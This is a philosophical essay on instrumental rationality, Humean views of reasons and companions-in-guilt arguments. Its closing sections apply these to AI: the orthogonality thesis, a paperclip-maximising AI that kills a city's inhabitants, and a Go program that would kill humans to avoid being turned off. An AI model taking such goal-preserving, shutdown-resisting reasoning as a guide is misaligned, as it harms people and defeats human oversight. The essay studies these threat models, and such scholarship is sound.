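These criticisms are about what the man wants, whereas the instrumental principle is about what he intends, which may be different. Suppose that two cyclists both intend to finish a long tour, and both know that they must mend a tyre tonight to do it, but neither intends to mend it. Joan would love to finish. Martin is carrying on out of stubbornness, and finishing would not serve anything he wants. Someone who accepts P1 can say that they are making the same mistake. A Humean without P1 has to say that Joan ought to mend her tyre and that Martin ought to go home. He can point out that both plans are bound to fail if the cyclists' beliefs are true, but he cannot say that this gives them a common reason to change their minds.

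That is a real loss, though the fire example makes it seem larger than it is. The shopper with her beans is incoherent in the same way as the man on the windowsill, but hardly anyone would be troubled by her. His case is so disturbing because he is about to lose something he badly wants, and a Humean can say that without P1. Broome would answer that both of them are irrational, however little is at stake. He may be right that the word "irrational" applies to both, but if Kolodny is also right, nobody has yet found a reason to avoid this sort of irrationality for its own sake.

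The Humean's harder choice is about the man's reason to jump. If it has real authority, the Humean has to explain how a desire can supply that authority without any requirement, and the explanation will depend on something like Schroeder's account of what reasons are. If the reason is only a fact about how jumping relates to the man's values, as Hubin thinks, the explanation is easy, but then having no more authority than that is no great objection to moral requirements.

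## From one categorical requirement to others

Most Humeans would rather keep the instrumental requirement than give it up. If a Humean keeps it and also concedes that it has authority over everyone, whatever they want, he has accepted P3. If P4 is also true, he can no longer dismiss moral requirements merely for being categorical. His most natural reply is that the instrumental principle requires much less of people than morality does, because it doesn't specify which ends they should have.

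### Combinations and ends

Read with wide scope, the instrumental principle forbids only a combination of attitudes. It never forbids an achievable end, because a person can keep such an end and comply by intending the means. An aid worker who intends to vaccinate a village complies by ordering the vaccine, and Caligula complies by ordering a whip. But Caligula violates "Do not torture" as soon as he sets out to torture someone, and forming further intentions cannot change that.

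The word "achievable" excludes some awkward cases. A man may intend to visit Easter Island, believe that he can get there only by air, and be too frightened to form the intention to fly. As long as he has that belief, he can comply with the principle only by giving up the trip, but a braver man with the same end could comply by booking a seat. Someone might also intend something contradictory, such as both attending a wedding and staying away from it, and nobody could coherently have that end. Excluding these cases doesn't bring the principle closer to morality, since torturing people is an achievable end.

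The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes further marks of structural requirements. We can often tell that someone violates one without knowing much about her situation. To judge whether a woman should go to medical school, we need to know about her chances, the cost, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. But if she intends to go, believes she must take the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it, we already know something is wrong. People can also agree about incoherence when they agree about little else. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think the first belief is mistaken and an anarcho-capitalist will think the second is, but both can see that the beliefs conflict.

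So the difference between structural and substantive requirements gives some Humeans a principled reason to accept structural requirements without accepting substantive ones. If a Humean doubts moral requirements because people disagree so much about ends, that disagreement gives them no reason to doubt a requirement that people with opposite ends can apply in the same way.

Rationalists also have little ground to object to the distinction between coherence and reasons, since some of them helped to develop it. In *Impartial Reason* (1983), Stephen Darwall argued against the view that all reasons depend on desires or ends. In an example that the encyclopedia adapts from him, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Darwall treated Jo's fault as a failure of coherence, which does not settle whether Jo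 has any reason to use the cleaver.

The distinction is much less useful to a Humean who shares Mackie's worry about authority. A stranger has no authority to order you to hand over your hat, and he does not gain any by ordering you to hand over your hat or your scarf, whichever you choose. Hampton can likewise ask where the instrumental principle gets its authority, even though it leaves Nora free to give up the tooth. A Humean who found such authority incredible, and now accepts it for structural requirements only, has not explained why he accepts it for those and no others.

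### Other requirements of coherence

The instrumental principle is probably not the only structural requirement, which complicates the Humean's position. Suppose that Tessa intends to attend both her sister's wedding in Leeds and a conference in Lisbon on Saturday afternoon, and believes that she cannot do both. She has bought tickets for both trips and intends every other step that either plan needs. If staying away from Lisbon counts as a means to attending the wedding, she could intend that too. She would then satisfy the instrumental principle but be even less coherent, since she would intend both to go to Lisbon and not to go. To explain her mistake, we need a separate requirement not to have intentions that one believes incompatible.

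Another candidate is Enkrasia, the requirement to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. The woman with the neglected aunt violates it. Lee (2020), in *Enkratic Rationality Is Instrumental Rationality*, argues that Enkrasia is only a special case of the instrumental requirement. That is right only if her belief that she ought to visit her aunt brings with it some end that the visit serves. This is easier to accept for people who care about doing what they ought than for someone who believes she ought to do something but doesn't care.

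Enkrasia can turn a requirement to believe that one morally ought to do something into a requirement to intend to do it, but it cannot supply the requirement on belief. Suppose the evidence required Carl to believe that he ought to keep his promise. He could not then reasonably satisfy Enkrasia by dropping the belief, so the two requirements together would require him to intend to keep the promise. A Humean can accept this reasoning and deny that the evidence ever supports such a belief when keeping the promise would serve nothing Carl wants.

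A Humean who accepts several structural requirements would like to know what they have in common, since otherwise he has only a longer list. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) proposes that attitudes are coherent, roughly, when it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world at once. This explains Tessa's case well, because her belief could not be true if both her intentions succeeded. It explains Nora's case less directly. She intends to keep her tooth and believes that she will keep it only if she books the filling, and both attitudes would fit a world in which she books. Her problem is that she does not intend to book. If we add, as Wallace does, that she believes she will not book, her attitudes can no longer all fit the world. But adding a belief of that kind does not help with the woman and her aunt, since it can be true both that she ought to go and that she will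 not. Applied in this simple way, the proposal gives the Humean a common principle for his requirements, but one that does not cover Enkrasia.

With a longer list, the Humean has to revise the closure clause. He can say that practical reason requires only coherence, but no longer that it requires only taking the means to one's ends. Many Kantians accept requirements of coherence too, and some philosophers have hoped to get more out of coherence by identifying what a person has reason to do with what she would want if she were fully coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, it is doubtful that such theories can reach acceptable results without smuggling substantive assumptions into the idea of full coherence.

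An example of Parfit's shows how easily this could happen. A man cares greatly about people who live less than a mile from his home and very little about people who live further away. He gives generously after a flood three-quarters of a mile away and nothing after a flood a mile and a quarter away. Most people would say that he treats like cases differently, which sounds like a complaint about coherence. But he thinks the cases are different, because one flood is nearer. To call them alike, we have to say that this difference in distance does not matter, which is a claim about what is worth caring about.

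### Whether means belong on the list

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan accepts that practical reason includes structural requirements but denies that the instrumental principle is one of them. Sylvan takes the word "instrumental" literally, so that instrumental reasoning starts from a state of affairs the agent means to bring about and ends in the intention to use something as a means to it. Much of what philosophers class as means-end reasoning does not fit this description. Someone who has decided to respect her flatmate's privacy concludes that she should knock and wait for an answer. Knocking *is* respecting his privacy on this occasion, rather than a means of producing respect. A person who values a scarf she rarely wears, because a friend gave it to her, does not treat it as a tool for promoting friendship. Even walking to the park to fly a kite is not exactly a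 means of flying it, since the walk only puts the person in a position to start.

Sylvan proposes replacing means and ends with relations between what a person does and the values she does it for the sake of. On this view, we should judge whether her intentions make sense given those values, some of which she respects or appreciates but does not try to promote.

Sylvan is right that philosophers have stretched the word "means", but the instrumental principle may still have something left to explain. Getting a filling is not a way of respecting a tooth. Nora would get one for the sake of the tooth, but only because it would prevent the tooth's loss, so the filling looks like an ordinary means. The man in search of rum is also hard to fit into Sylvan's account, since he may not think his drive across town serves anything of value.

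If the principle were replaced with a requirement that actions fit the agent's values, P1 would be false as it stands. But the new requirement would also apply to everyone, so rationalists could use it to rerun the argument against Humeans. If those values are whatever the agent happens to have, the new requirement is no closer to morality than the old one, since Caligula's cruelties may fit well with his love of domination.

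### Pain on a future Tuesday

Prudence, or concern for one's own future good, would be a more serious addition to the list because it is a requirement about ends. A twenty-year-old smoker who does not care whether he is ill at sixty, and has no plans that illness would spoil, can be perfectly coherent. If reason still requires him to care, even the revised closure clause is false.

The standard example is Parfit's hedonist, who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. In Parfit's own version, he minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday comes, and he knows that he will be the one in agony and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. Parfit argued that we have no reason to prefer a pain because it falls on a Tuesday, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

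Nobody is quite like this, but Parfit thought common attitudes resemble it. He imagined another man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks eleven months from now. It is hard to believe that a pain matters half as much because it comes in week 53 instead of week 52. People who put off the dentist also discount later pain, though their concern fades gradually rather than dropping at a particular date.

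Street defends the coherence of future-Tuesday indifference. Besides the man whose preferences change at midnight, she describes Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. When we imagine him in detail, he resembles a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, who feels pain but is detached from it. This detachment means that Indy hardly suffers on Tuesdays, so it is sensible for him to schedule his operations then.

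*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that Indy is not the case we should be judging. If his captors locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. So his preferences may respond to how the pain feels and not to the day. To separate the two, the post imagines a machine that will give him either the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he is not really indifferent to Tuesdays, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

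This is a good way to isolate the case, though the verdict still rests on intuition. A Humean can say, as Street does about Caligula, that we should not trust our reactions to such a strange creature. But our reaction to Caligula may come from moral horror, which a Humean can explain without supposing that Caligula is mistaken about his reasons. The man who chooses agony on Tuesday hurts only himself, and people still think he is making a mistake.

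A Humean can also reply that when the agony comes, the man will want it to stop. If his reasons depend on everything he will want during his life, and not only on what he wants now, he has an excellent reason to choose Wednesday. This gives the Humean a requirement of prudence that still comes from desires. The *Practical Reason* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it may be an "unstable compromise". The man does not now care about the desires he will have on Tuesday, yet they are supposed to give him a reason now. The Humean then has to explain why other people's present desires give the man no reason. He can answer that the Tuesday desires will be the man's own, and most people would accept that this matters a great deal. But this is a claim about which desires count, and the Humean cannot derive it from the requirement to take the means to one's present ends.

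Alternatively, Humeans can count only present desires and say that the man has no reason to avoid the agony. This position is consistent and keeps the closure clause. It also means that a Humean who rejects moral requirements must, for the same reason, reject a requirement that many people find more obvious than morality.

Fletcher turns this last point into a companions-in-guilt argument. If the arguments for moral error theory work, similar arguments show that nothing is ever good or bad for anyone. But some pains are surely bad for the people who have them. So the arguments for moral error theory do not work.

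The first step is the more doubtful, because facts about what is good for a person might reduce to something harmless, such as facts about pleasure. Fletcher resists this with an imaginary community whose members think that only contemplation makes a life go well. They advise one another to have fun only if it helps their contemplation, and they envy people who have more time for it. They seem to be talking about what is good for people, just as we do, and they do not mean pleasure. Fletcher allows that such cases are not decisive. Because these people want to contemplate, the case also does little against a reduction to desire, which is the one a Humean would choose. A better example would be parents who tell a restless child that contemplation will be good for him whether or not he ever comes to want it, and who also seem to make sense.

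Even if "bad for him" does not mean "contrary to his desires", a Humean can accept that Tuesday's agony will be bad for the man and deny that this gives him a reason to avoid it. Fletcher counts reasons as part of what is at stake, so the Humean would be rejecting part of the second step. That denial is hard to accept, but perhaps not too hard for someone who already denies that Caligula has a reason to stop.

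### Who has to prove what

Humeans sometimes suggest that they don't need to argue for the closure clause. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the philosopher Robert Nozick called instrumental rationality "the default theory", because everyone who discusses rationality can take it for granted. Rationalists then seem to have the burden of justifying any further requirements.

Schmidt replies that what everyone takes for granted is the instrumental principle, and the Humean theory is the principle *together with* the closure clause. Let I stand for the principle and C for the closure clause:

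- The Humean asserts I and C.
- The rationalist asserts I and not-C.

Both views include I, but one adds C and the other adds its denial. Neither view follows from the other, so neither is the weaker claim. Someone who accepted only what they share would assert I and suspend judgement about C, so she would not be a Humean. Agreement about I therefore does not support the Humean view, just as two people's agreement that there is milk in the fridge does not support one's further claim that there is nothing else in it.

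This refutes the idea that Humeans win by claiming less. The burden of proof may still fall on their opponents, however, because people do not always treat denials and assertions alike. Someone who denies that there are dragons can usually wait for evidence of one. A Humean may likewise believe in no requirements on ends until somebody gives a good argument for one.

*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* places the Humean between the rationalist and a nihilist, who thinks that there are no practical reasons at all. As *Practical Nihilism* describes the strategy, any argument that takes us from nihilism to the Humean view will also take us on to rationalism, and the nihilist can use any Humean objection to rationalism against the Humean. If we should start by believing in as few requirements as possible, nihilism has a better claim than the Humean view to be the default.

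"Any argument" is too strong. Dreier's argument that people cannot be open to reasons without the means/ends rule was offered for the first step, and it does not obviously work for the second. But a Humean who relies on it has accepted that the instrumental principle needs support, and he cannot also treat his theory as the default in the absence of argument.

### A companion both similar and secure

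The instrumental principle and prudence have opposite weaknesses as companions for morality. Most Humeans accept the instrumental principle, but it is structural, whereas morality is about ends. Prudence is also about ends, but Humeans find it much easier to reject. A better companion would be as much like morality as prudence is and as hard for Humeans to reject as the instrumental principle.

Cowie (2014), in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, argues that looking for a better companion will not help. Suppose that some argument, X, shows that the companion exists. There are two possibilities:

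- No argument like X works for morality. Then there is a reason to keep the companion that is not a reason to keep morality, and the two do not stand or fall together.
- An argument like X does work for morality. Then defenders of morality can use that argument directly, and the companion is redundant.

Cowie's main target is the version that appeals to reasons for belief. Some philosophers defend these reasons by arguing that denying them is self-defeating, but denying moral reasons is not. So even if the defence succeeds, it shows only that we must accept reasons for belief despite their being categorical, not that being categorical is harmless.

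The philosophy of mathematics has a parallel. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should believe in numbers, even though abstract objects are strange, because science cannot do without them. They did not conclude that we should accept abstract objects in general, or even mathematical objects that science does not need.

Cowie's dilemma also applies to the instrumental principle. If we accept the principle because nobody could be open to reasons without it, as Dreier argues, or because complying with it is part of valuing anything, as Street holds, nothing similar supports a rule against torture. A Humean can then say that he accepts this one categorical requirement because it has support that moral ones lack. If instead we accept the principle because Nora is so obviously making a mistake, it is at least as obvious that people who torture babies for fun are doing something wrong,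 and we can argue for a moral requirement directly from that, without Nora's case.

The objection from redundancy is weaker than the objection from disparity. Someone might find it obvious that torture is wrong until she reads Mackie and begins to wonder whether anything could have that sort of authority. Telling her again that torture is obviously wrong will not help much, because she now has an argument against trusting that conviction. Showing her that Mackie's argument would also imply that Nora has made no mistake may help, because it gives her a reason to distrust the argument. Her conviction can then count as much as it did before. Cowie assumes that the direct argument for morality is sufficient by itself, but it may be sufficient only once Mackie's argument has been answered.

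Cosker-Rowland (2016), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, answers the objection from disparity. Fossils count in favour of believing in dinosaurs, and a drowning woman's need counts in favour of saving her. The word "reason" seems to pick out the same relation in both cases, rather than having two unrelated meanings as "bank" does. If reasons for belief exist and are categorical, we already accept this relation, and accepting moral reasons adds more instances of it rather than a new kind of thing. The only remaining objection is to the greater number of instances, which is a weak objection when the alternative is to hold that most moral talk is in error.

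Cosker-Rowland illustrates this with a young child who knows all about an island in the South Pacific, including that 246 people live there, that they got the internet on 3 December 2013, and that their favourite food is passion fruit yoghurt. Her parent has just come back from the island and knows that she is right and that nothing explains how she knows. It would be odd for the parent to keep expecting her to get the next question about the island wrong on the grounds that such knowledge would be too strange. The parent should still distrust fortune-tellers, who claim to know about other things.

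How much of this carries over to the instrumental principle depends on the kind of Humean. One kind holds that the filling's power to save the tooth counts in favour of Nora's booking it, and that "counts in favour" cannot be explained in other terms. He accepts the relation that moral reasons involve, so he cannot call moral reasons too strange to exist. He can only say that the relation never holds without a desire, and he needs an argument for that. Schroeder and Hubin, by contrast, explain Nora's reason by how booking relates to what she wants or values, so they never accepted a relation that moral reasons could share. A Humean who accepts only the wide-scope principle hasn't accepted one either, because that principle forbids a combination of attitudes, and a ban on a combination is not a fact that counts in favour of anything. The difference between structural and substantive requirements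 does give him a reply.

Cowie gives a further argument, about the nature of reasons for belief, in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015). An error theorist can accept a departure board as evidence that a train leaves at 8:25 and deny that it gives her a categorical reason to believe this. Her opponent can rule this out only by saying that the reason is nothing more than the evidence. But then reasons for belief are just facts about what makes what probable, and they lack the feature they were supposed to share with moral reasons.

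The same dilemma applies to the instrumental requirement. A determined sceptic can deny it unless it is only a fact about what saves teeth, in which case it is quite unlike morality.

In *Bad News for Moral Error Theorists*, Das (2017) argues that no general argument of Cowie's kind can succeed. In Das's view, the two sides disagree about whether reasons for belief are strongly categorical, meaning that they do not depend on any end or standard, rather than about whether there are reasons for belief. Finlay thinks that moral reasons are always relative to some end. Das argues that what error theorists say against Finlay, in favour of strongly categorical moral reasons, works equally well for reasons for belief. For the instrumental principle, we still need to return to P2 and ask whether the principle's demands depend on the agent's ends, which Cowie's general dilemma cannot settle.

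Michael Campbell also defends reasons for belief as a companion, pointing out that it would be absurd to say "I have evidence that p but no reason to believe it". If people cannot sensibly separate evidence from reasons, an error theorist cannot accept that there is evidence while denying that there are reasons for belief. The corresponding remark about means is much less absurd. The man looking for rum can intelligibly say that he is going to get some, that he will have to drive across town for it, and that there is no good reason to make the trip, though we may think badly of his plan.

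## Whether intelligence would bring moral constraints

If reason demanded moral conduct of everyone who can work out the means to an end, we might hope that a very intelligent machine would discover this and behave well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we cannot count on it. According to his orthogonality thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

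Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He compares this to instrumental rationality, but a person can have the skill and still violate the instrumental principle. The man on the windowsill of the burning hotel violates it even if he is a gifted engineer who has calculated his fall precisely. Conversely, the woman who mixes petrol with her tonic has predicted badly but has not violated the principle.

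### Possible minds and rational ones

Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis draws support from the Humean theory of motivation but does not presuppose it. That theory holds that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. It is separate from the Humean view of reasons. Someone can think that Carl has a reason to keep his promise regardless of what he wants, and also that he will keep it only if some desire moves him.

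Even if beliefs alone can motivate, Bostrom sees three ways the thesis could still be true. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. It might be extremely intelligent yet never form the beliefs that would move it. Or its makers might build it so strangely that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires. None of the three depends on a Humean view of reasons, but the second assumes that moral knowledge does not come with intelligence, which some of his opponents dispute.

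People can take the orthogonality thesis to mean either of two things:

- A highly intelligent agent with more or less any final goal is possible.
- Such an agent need not violate any requirement of reason.

Bostrom asserts only the first. He takes no stand on whether Parfit's hedonist, who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, is irrational, as long as we grant that such a man could be intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, likewise says that the thesis describes which minds could exist and makes no claim about how things ought to be. He suggests thinking of a paperclip-maker as built "entirely out of is-questions". It calculates how many paperclips each action would produce and which action would produce the most. It never works out what is justified, so we cannot learn what is justified by watching it.

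A rationalist can therefore accept the first claim and reject the second. He can hold that the paperclip-maker violates categorical requirements that still apply to it, just as the law still applies to a brilliant criminal who breaks it. The companions-in-guilt argument bears only on the second claim, so it could be sound however many paperclip-makers there were.

Neither claim is about how likely it is that an intelligent machine would have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then rely on a stronger one about likelihood. Myers and Everett seem to make this kind of mistake in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*. They start from the point that a more intelligent agent would not necessarily be more moral, and infer that more intelligence alone "cannot reduce the danger". Exercise does not guarantee a long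 life either, but it can improve one's chances. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws only the more careful conclusion that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goals, so we should not be extremely confident before releasing one.

### From means to moral conduct

To get from the companions-in-guilt argument to a machine that behaves morally, one would need a chain of claims like this:

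1. The machine reasons about the means to its ends.
2. So the instrumental principle, which is a categorical requirement, binds it.
3. So moral requirements may bind it too.
4. Moral requirements do bind it.
5. It recognises that they do.
6. This recognition moves it.
7. It complies.

The argument supports only the second and third claims. P1, P2 and P3 are meant to establish the second, and P4 is meant to establish the third. Each of the last four claims needs its own premise.

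Even the step from reasoning about means to being bound by requirements of reason is less secure for machines than for people. A satnav finds the quickest way to the airport. If it directs a driver into a river, it has malfunctioned, but nobody thinks it has violated a requirement of reason. It selects means without being subject to any "ought". One could answer that a superintelligence, unlike a satnav, would have ends of its own, but whether it would depends on what it takes to have an end.

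In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, a reply to critics of the risk argument, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) treats an AI's goal as whatever it acts towards achieving. This definition is sensible for predicting the machine's behaviour. Taken strictly, though, it means that the machine can never fail to pursue its goals, so the instrumental principle would place no constraint on it. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defines goals more loosely, treating talk of them as a way of characterising patterns in behaviour. A pattern allows for lapses, and these might violate the principle. But we would still need to explain why a lapse was irrational and not just a fault in the machine.

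Some philosophers would reject the second claim for other reasons. If *Against All Reason?* is right, there is no general instrumental norm to bind anyone. Korsgaard thinks the norm binds agents who give laws to themselves, which a machine might not do. Kong thinks instrumental norms come from efficiency and good reasoning about causes. If so, a machine could more easily fall under them, but we could not infer from this whether it also falls under moral norms.

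Intelligence also does not help to show that moral requirements do apply to this machine, rather than that they may. That takes an argument that there are moral requirements and that this machine is subject to them. Korsgaard's claim in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* would help a little, because it would add a requirement about ends, though not necessarily a moral one.

Even if moral requirements bind the machine, it still has to find this out. *Against Coercion* (2026) estimates that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is "a decent chance" that people and machines will agree about morality. It does not claim certainty, because how anyone discovers such truths is an open question. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites research in which existing language models show consistently high moral understanding, and objects to the assumption that a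 superintelligence would have only a primitive grasp of morality. That research is a good reason to expect capable machines to know what people consider wrong, but they could know this without thinking that they have any reason to avoid it.

The sixth claim relies on motivational internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings at least a minimal motivation to act on it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 percent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45 percent towards the opposite view. Many internalists claim this link only for people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, which a machine might not be.

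Dung argues that even strong internalism would not help. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give sound advice but never be moved by any of it. Internalists can accept that such a man could exist, but they say he is not making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. They could say the same about a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone, which Dung calls "not comforting". If internalism is true, whoever sincerely judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it, but an intelligent machine might still never make such a judgement.

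On a bolder view, intelligence would guarantee moral constraints, because anything intelligent enough to understand what is right must be moved by it. Yudkowsky calls this view "universalist moral internalism" and acknowledges that it contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Its defenders have to explain what is missing from a machine that can predict everything people will say and think about right and wrong but is not moved by what is right. They could say that the machine does not truly understand morality, but if it predicts and plans just as well without that understanding, Bostrom would still call it intelligent.

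Motivation may also be too weak to produce action. Finlay's Jason has some motivation to pursue his brother's wife, but he never does. Similarly, a machine could have some motivation to spare people and a much stronger one to make paperclips. And because it must be possible to violate a requirement, proving that a machine is bound by one could not guarantee that it will comply. *Against Coercion* contrasts moral laws with physical laws, which nobody can break. The man on the windowsill breaks a requirement much simpler than any moral one, even though he has every relevant fact.

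Häggström combines the main missing premises into the "Moral Realism Tall Order": there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and knowing it compels such an agent to act on it. His version of internalism is stronger than the usual one because it covers compliance as well as motivation. He doubts that all three claims are true but thinks we should give some probability to that possibility.

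Even a machine that complied with morality might not be good for us. Häggström recalls a possibility that Bostrom raised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the true morality requires maximising pleasure, a perfectly moral machine might convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

### An agent that wants only paperclips

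Suppose an AI, which Yudkowsky calls Clippy, wants there to be as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. It knows a great deal about steel, and enough about people to predict what they will do. It works out that it can make more paperclips by taking a city apart for the metal, and that the inhabitants will resist unless it kills them first. It intends every step it believes necessary and carries them all out.

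Clippy complies with the instrumental principle, so anyone who thinks it is making a mistake has to appeal to something else. Hampton, Korsgaard, Dreier, Street and Hubin wrote mainly about human agents, but their views have fairly clear implications for Clippy:

| | Does it violate a requirement of reason? | Would better reasoning reveal this? | Would its conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton | Yes, if there are moral norms with objective authority, which her argument makes easier to believe but does not prove | Perhaps, if it can discover norms about ends | Not necessarily |
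| Korsgaard | Yes, if it is an agent in her sense, because acting commits it to the categorical imperative | Yes, if it reflects on what acting involves | It ought to, but Clippy could violate the requirement |
| Dreier | No, because it follows the means/ends rule and can fairly ask for a further reason to follow any other | There is no violation to reveal | Only if it found better means |
| Street | No, if it really values paperclips and acts as that value implies | There is no violation to reveal | Only if it had overlooked something that its own values imply |
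| Hubin | No, because killing the inhabitants serves the only thing it values | There is no violation to reveal | Only if it was pursuing something that did not lead to more paperclips |

The verdicts in the first column depend on details of the case. Street's verdict assumes that Clippy values paperclips, which on her view involves judging that it has reasons to make them. If its thinking consists entirely of is-questions, it makes no such judgements. Street would then have to say that it has no reasons at all, and so no reason to kill anyone, even though it would still kill people. Hubin lets a person's other ends count against an end that frustrates them, but Clippy has no other ends. If its makers had also given it a fondness for engineers, Hubin could say that it had a reason to spare some of the inhabitants.

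The five philosophers disagree sharply about whether Clippy is making a mistake, and hardly at all about whether it would stop. Only on Korsgaard's view does a moral requirement follow from the nature of action itself, so that Clippy could find it simply by thinking about what it is doing. Even then, it might think about something else. (None of these views implies that the inhabitants should put up with Clippy, just as Street's view does not imply that anyone should put up with Caligula.)

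### Whether intelligence includes judging ends

Some philosophers think that Clippy as described is not fully intelligent. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021) examines an argument that AI may wipe out humanity. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true in some sense of "intelligence", but that the two premises use different senses. The first is about general intelligence, the kind humans have but much greater, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill in achieving a given goal.

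People with general intelligence can step back from a goal and ask whether it matters. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A chess-playing machine that threatened humanity would also have to think beyond the game, because it would have to notice that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why such a machine could think about being turned off but not about whether winning matters.

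Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary program that plays Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and decide to kill all humans to improve its chances. But they do not seem to suppose that it could think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Allowing the first thought but not the second looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

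Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought doesn't mean being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to conclude that the moon is. If "important" means "important for winning at Go", the Go program would be right to conclude that nothing is more important than winning. He admits to assuming here that there is no other standard of importance, so he goes on to discuss moral realism.

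The thoughts that Müller and Cannon say the program isn't supposed to have are also of different kinds. "Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones" is about coherence, so a Humean can let the program think it. Another is "Stabbing the human hurts them, and should thus be avoided". Any good predictor would know that stabbing hurts the human, but it might not accept that stabbing should therefore be avoided. The thoughts that could save anyone are about which ends are worth having, and Humeans have a reason to treat these differently from thoughts about means. Müller and Cannon's complaint that the line is arbitrary is close to P4, and a Humean can answer it in the same ways, for example by distinguishing structural from substantive requirements.

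Clippy may reflect on its goal and still keep it. Häggström imagines Clippy wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should almost always keep its current goal. Yudkowsky compares this with offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse the pill because he does not want people killed.

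Clippy would rewrite its own goal in exceptional cases. It would do so if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless Clippy made ecosystem preservation its goal, and promised 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. But this would hardly be moral progress, because Clippy would make the change for the sake of the paperclips.

This explanation assumes that an agent can assess its goals only by the goals it already has. Häggström concedes that his defence is a little circular here, because such stable final goals might be impossible if the Tall Order were true. Korsgaard would certainly object that an agent can ask whether its end is good. Still, Müller and Cannon need more than the ability to ask. They need the answer to be a moral one, and they need Clippy to act on it. They consider the reply that it might see what is right and lack any motivation to do it, and say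 only that this would need a defence. So they have found a premise that the risk argument needs and that its defenders had not argued for, but they have not shown that it is false. (They also accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage.)

### Learning what the goal is

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, explains in more detail how an intelligent machine might come to reason morally, relying mostly on claims that Bostrom accepts. The goal "maximise paperclips" is much vaguer than it sounds. It does not settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can ever use because all the paper has been turned into clips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

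It is not obvious how a machine could correct its own goal. If it does so by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, and in *Machines learning values* (2020) still lists it as one of the main philosophical problems for teaching machines our values.

Petersen answers that the machine can fill in its goal by looking for overall coherence among its possible goals and its beliefs. Coherence is definite enough to guide the machine but too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks people do something similar. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it. But "happiness" was too vague to tell him what to do, so finding the means is hard to separate from working out the end.

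Petersen agrees that coherence alone is not enough, since a coherent Caligula seems possible. He thinks a superintelligence would also have certain beliefs about personal identity. He starts with Street's version of the future-Tuesday case, in which a person ends up plotting against her own Tuesday self. Planning coherently therefore seems to require cooperating to some extent with one's future selves. But engineers can copy and split software, so there may be no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor that takes over its project.

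Petersen then argues that, as the machine directs its successors towards its goals, it will see that its designers directed it towards theirs, and it will try to make its goals cohere with what they wanted. Even if one designer wanted revenge on a former boss, there are no sharp lines between her goals and other people's. So the machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks just is ethical reasoning.

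The argument is weakest where it moves from successors to designers. A machine that wants paperclips in the future has a reason to care what its successors do, but it doesn't follow that it has any reason to care what its makers wanted. A woman may know that her parents had her so that someone would take over the family shop, and become a dentist anyway. The makers' intentions would help the machine work out what they *meant* by "paperclip", but that matters to it only if it already aims to do what they meant. The absence of sharp lines doesn't help the argument much either, since noon is quite different from midnight even though there is no sharp line between day and night.

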